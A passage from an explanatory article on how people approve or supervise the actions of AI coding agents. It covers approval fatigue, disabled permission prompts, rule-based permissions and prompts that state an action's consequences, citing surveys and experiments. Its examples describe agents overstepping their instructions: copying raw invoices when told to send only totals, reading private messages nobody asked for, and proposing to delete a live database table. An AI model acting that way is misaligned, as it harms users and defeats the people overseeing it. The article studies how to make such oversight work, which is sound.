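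The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People had refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Anthropic's figures in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some people seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late to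 stop a deletion.

Others bypass the safeguard, as the nurses with copied barcodes did. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of mishandled files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

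*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, but they suggest that warning developers about approval fatigue, the tendency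 to stop examining requests after seeing too many, would do little good.

### Asking less often

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It describes a move toward matching the kind of oversight to a task's length and risk, such as by having people review a plan before the agent starts.

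People don't necessarily give prompts more attention when there are fewer of them. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

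The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent when people decided each case. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that triggered a prompt. Among people prompted about permanently deleting an old work timesheet, 59 percent of those with rules approved it, compared with 35 percent of those who saw every prompt.

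Yan's experiment doesn't explain why. People who have set up rules may feel that the system has already screened whatever reaches them, much as a second nurse may rely on the first nurse's check. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The session was too short to show the effect of seeing fewer prompts for months, and 11 prompts in a few minutes is still frequent.

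The timing of a prompt matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a formula that weighs the time a check takes against the time lost redoing work after an undetected error. In a test with 48 people, checks placed partway through a task reduced completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. This supports pausing at chosen points, as surgical teams do. But Zhou and colleagues measured time, so their result doesn't show whether people would catch more of an agent's dangerous actions.

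### Showing what the action will do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested more specific prompts. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

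Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
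| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last prompt showed people that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, which they could compare with the instruction to send totals only. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first to the last is large.

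That improvement might shrink in daily use. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so people had good reason to read them, and nobody saw enough prompts to form a habit. A developer who sees one dangerous command a month may stop reading statements of consequences as quickly as they would stop reading any other text. The better prompts also took people about twice as long, which would be hard to accept for hundreds of requests a day.

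### Clicking "approve" or typing the target

None of these prompts made people type the name of what the agent was about to change. The best evidence for requiring this is still Adelman and colleagues' hospital trial, in which retyping a patient's identity prevented more errors than clicking to confirm it. Applying that result to people who supervise agents is an inference.

Suppose the agent in the backup example needs a developer's approval each night to delete its test copy, "customers_test", and she has clicked "approve" every night for months. Tonight the agent proposes to delete "customers", the live table. If the approval box only displays the table's name, the check depends on her noticing that "_test" is missing.

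A better prompt would leave the name out and ask which table the agent should delete. The developer types "customers_test", and the software finds that this doesn't match the agent's command. This could work even if she types the name out of habit, because the name she habitually types is the right one and the agent has chosen the wrong table.

This check fails when the developer and the agent share the habit. If tonight's copy contains results that the company needs to keep, the agent may still propose deleting "customers_test", and the developer may type the name as usual. Because the names match, the deletion would go ahead and the results would be lost. A rule that protects the table until someone releases it would be more reliable.

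The developer also has to know the name without getting it from the agent. If the agent chose the name an hour ago, she would have to look it up, perhaps in the agent's messages, and would then be copying its answer. The prompt could instead ask for something she knows independently, such as whether the table is a test copy or live data.

Typing is also slow. Retyping took 6.6 seconds in the hospital trial. At that rate, 300 prompts would add 33 minutes to a session, and users would probably switch them off. It makes more sense to reserve typing for the few irreversible actions.
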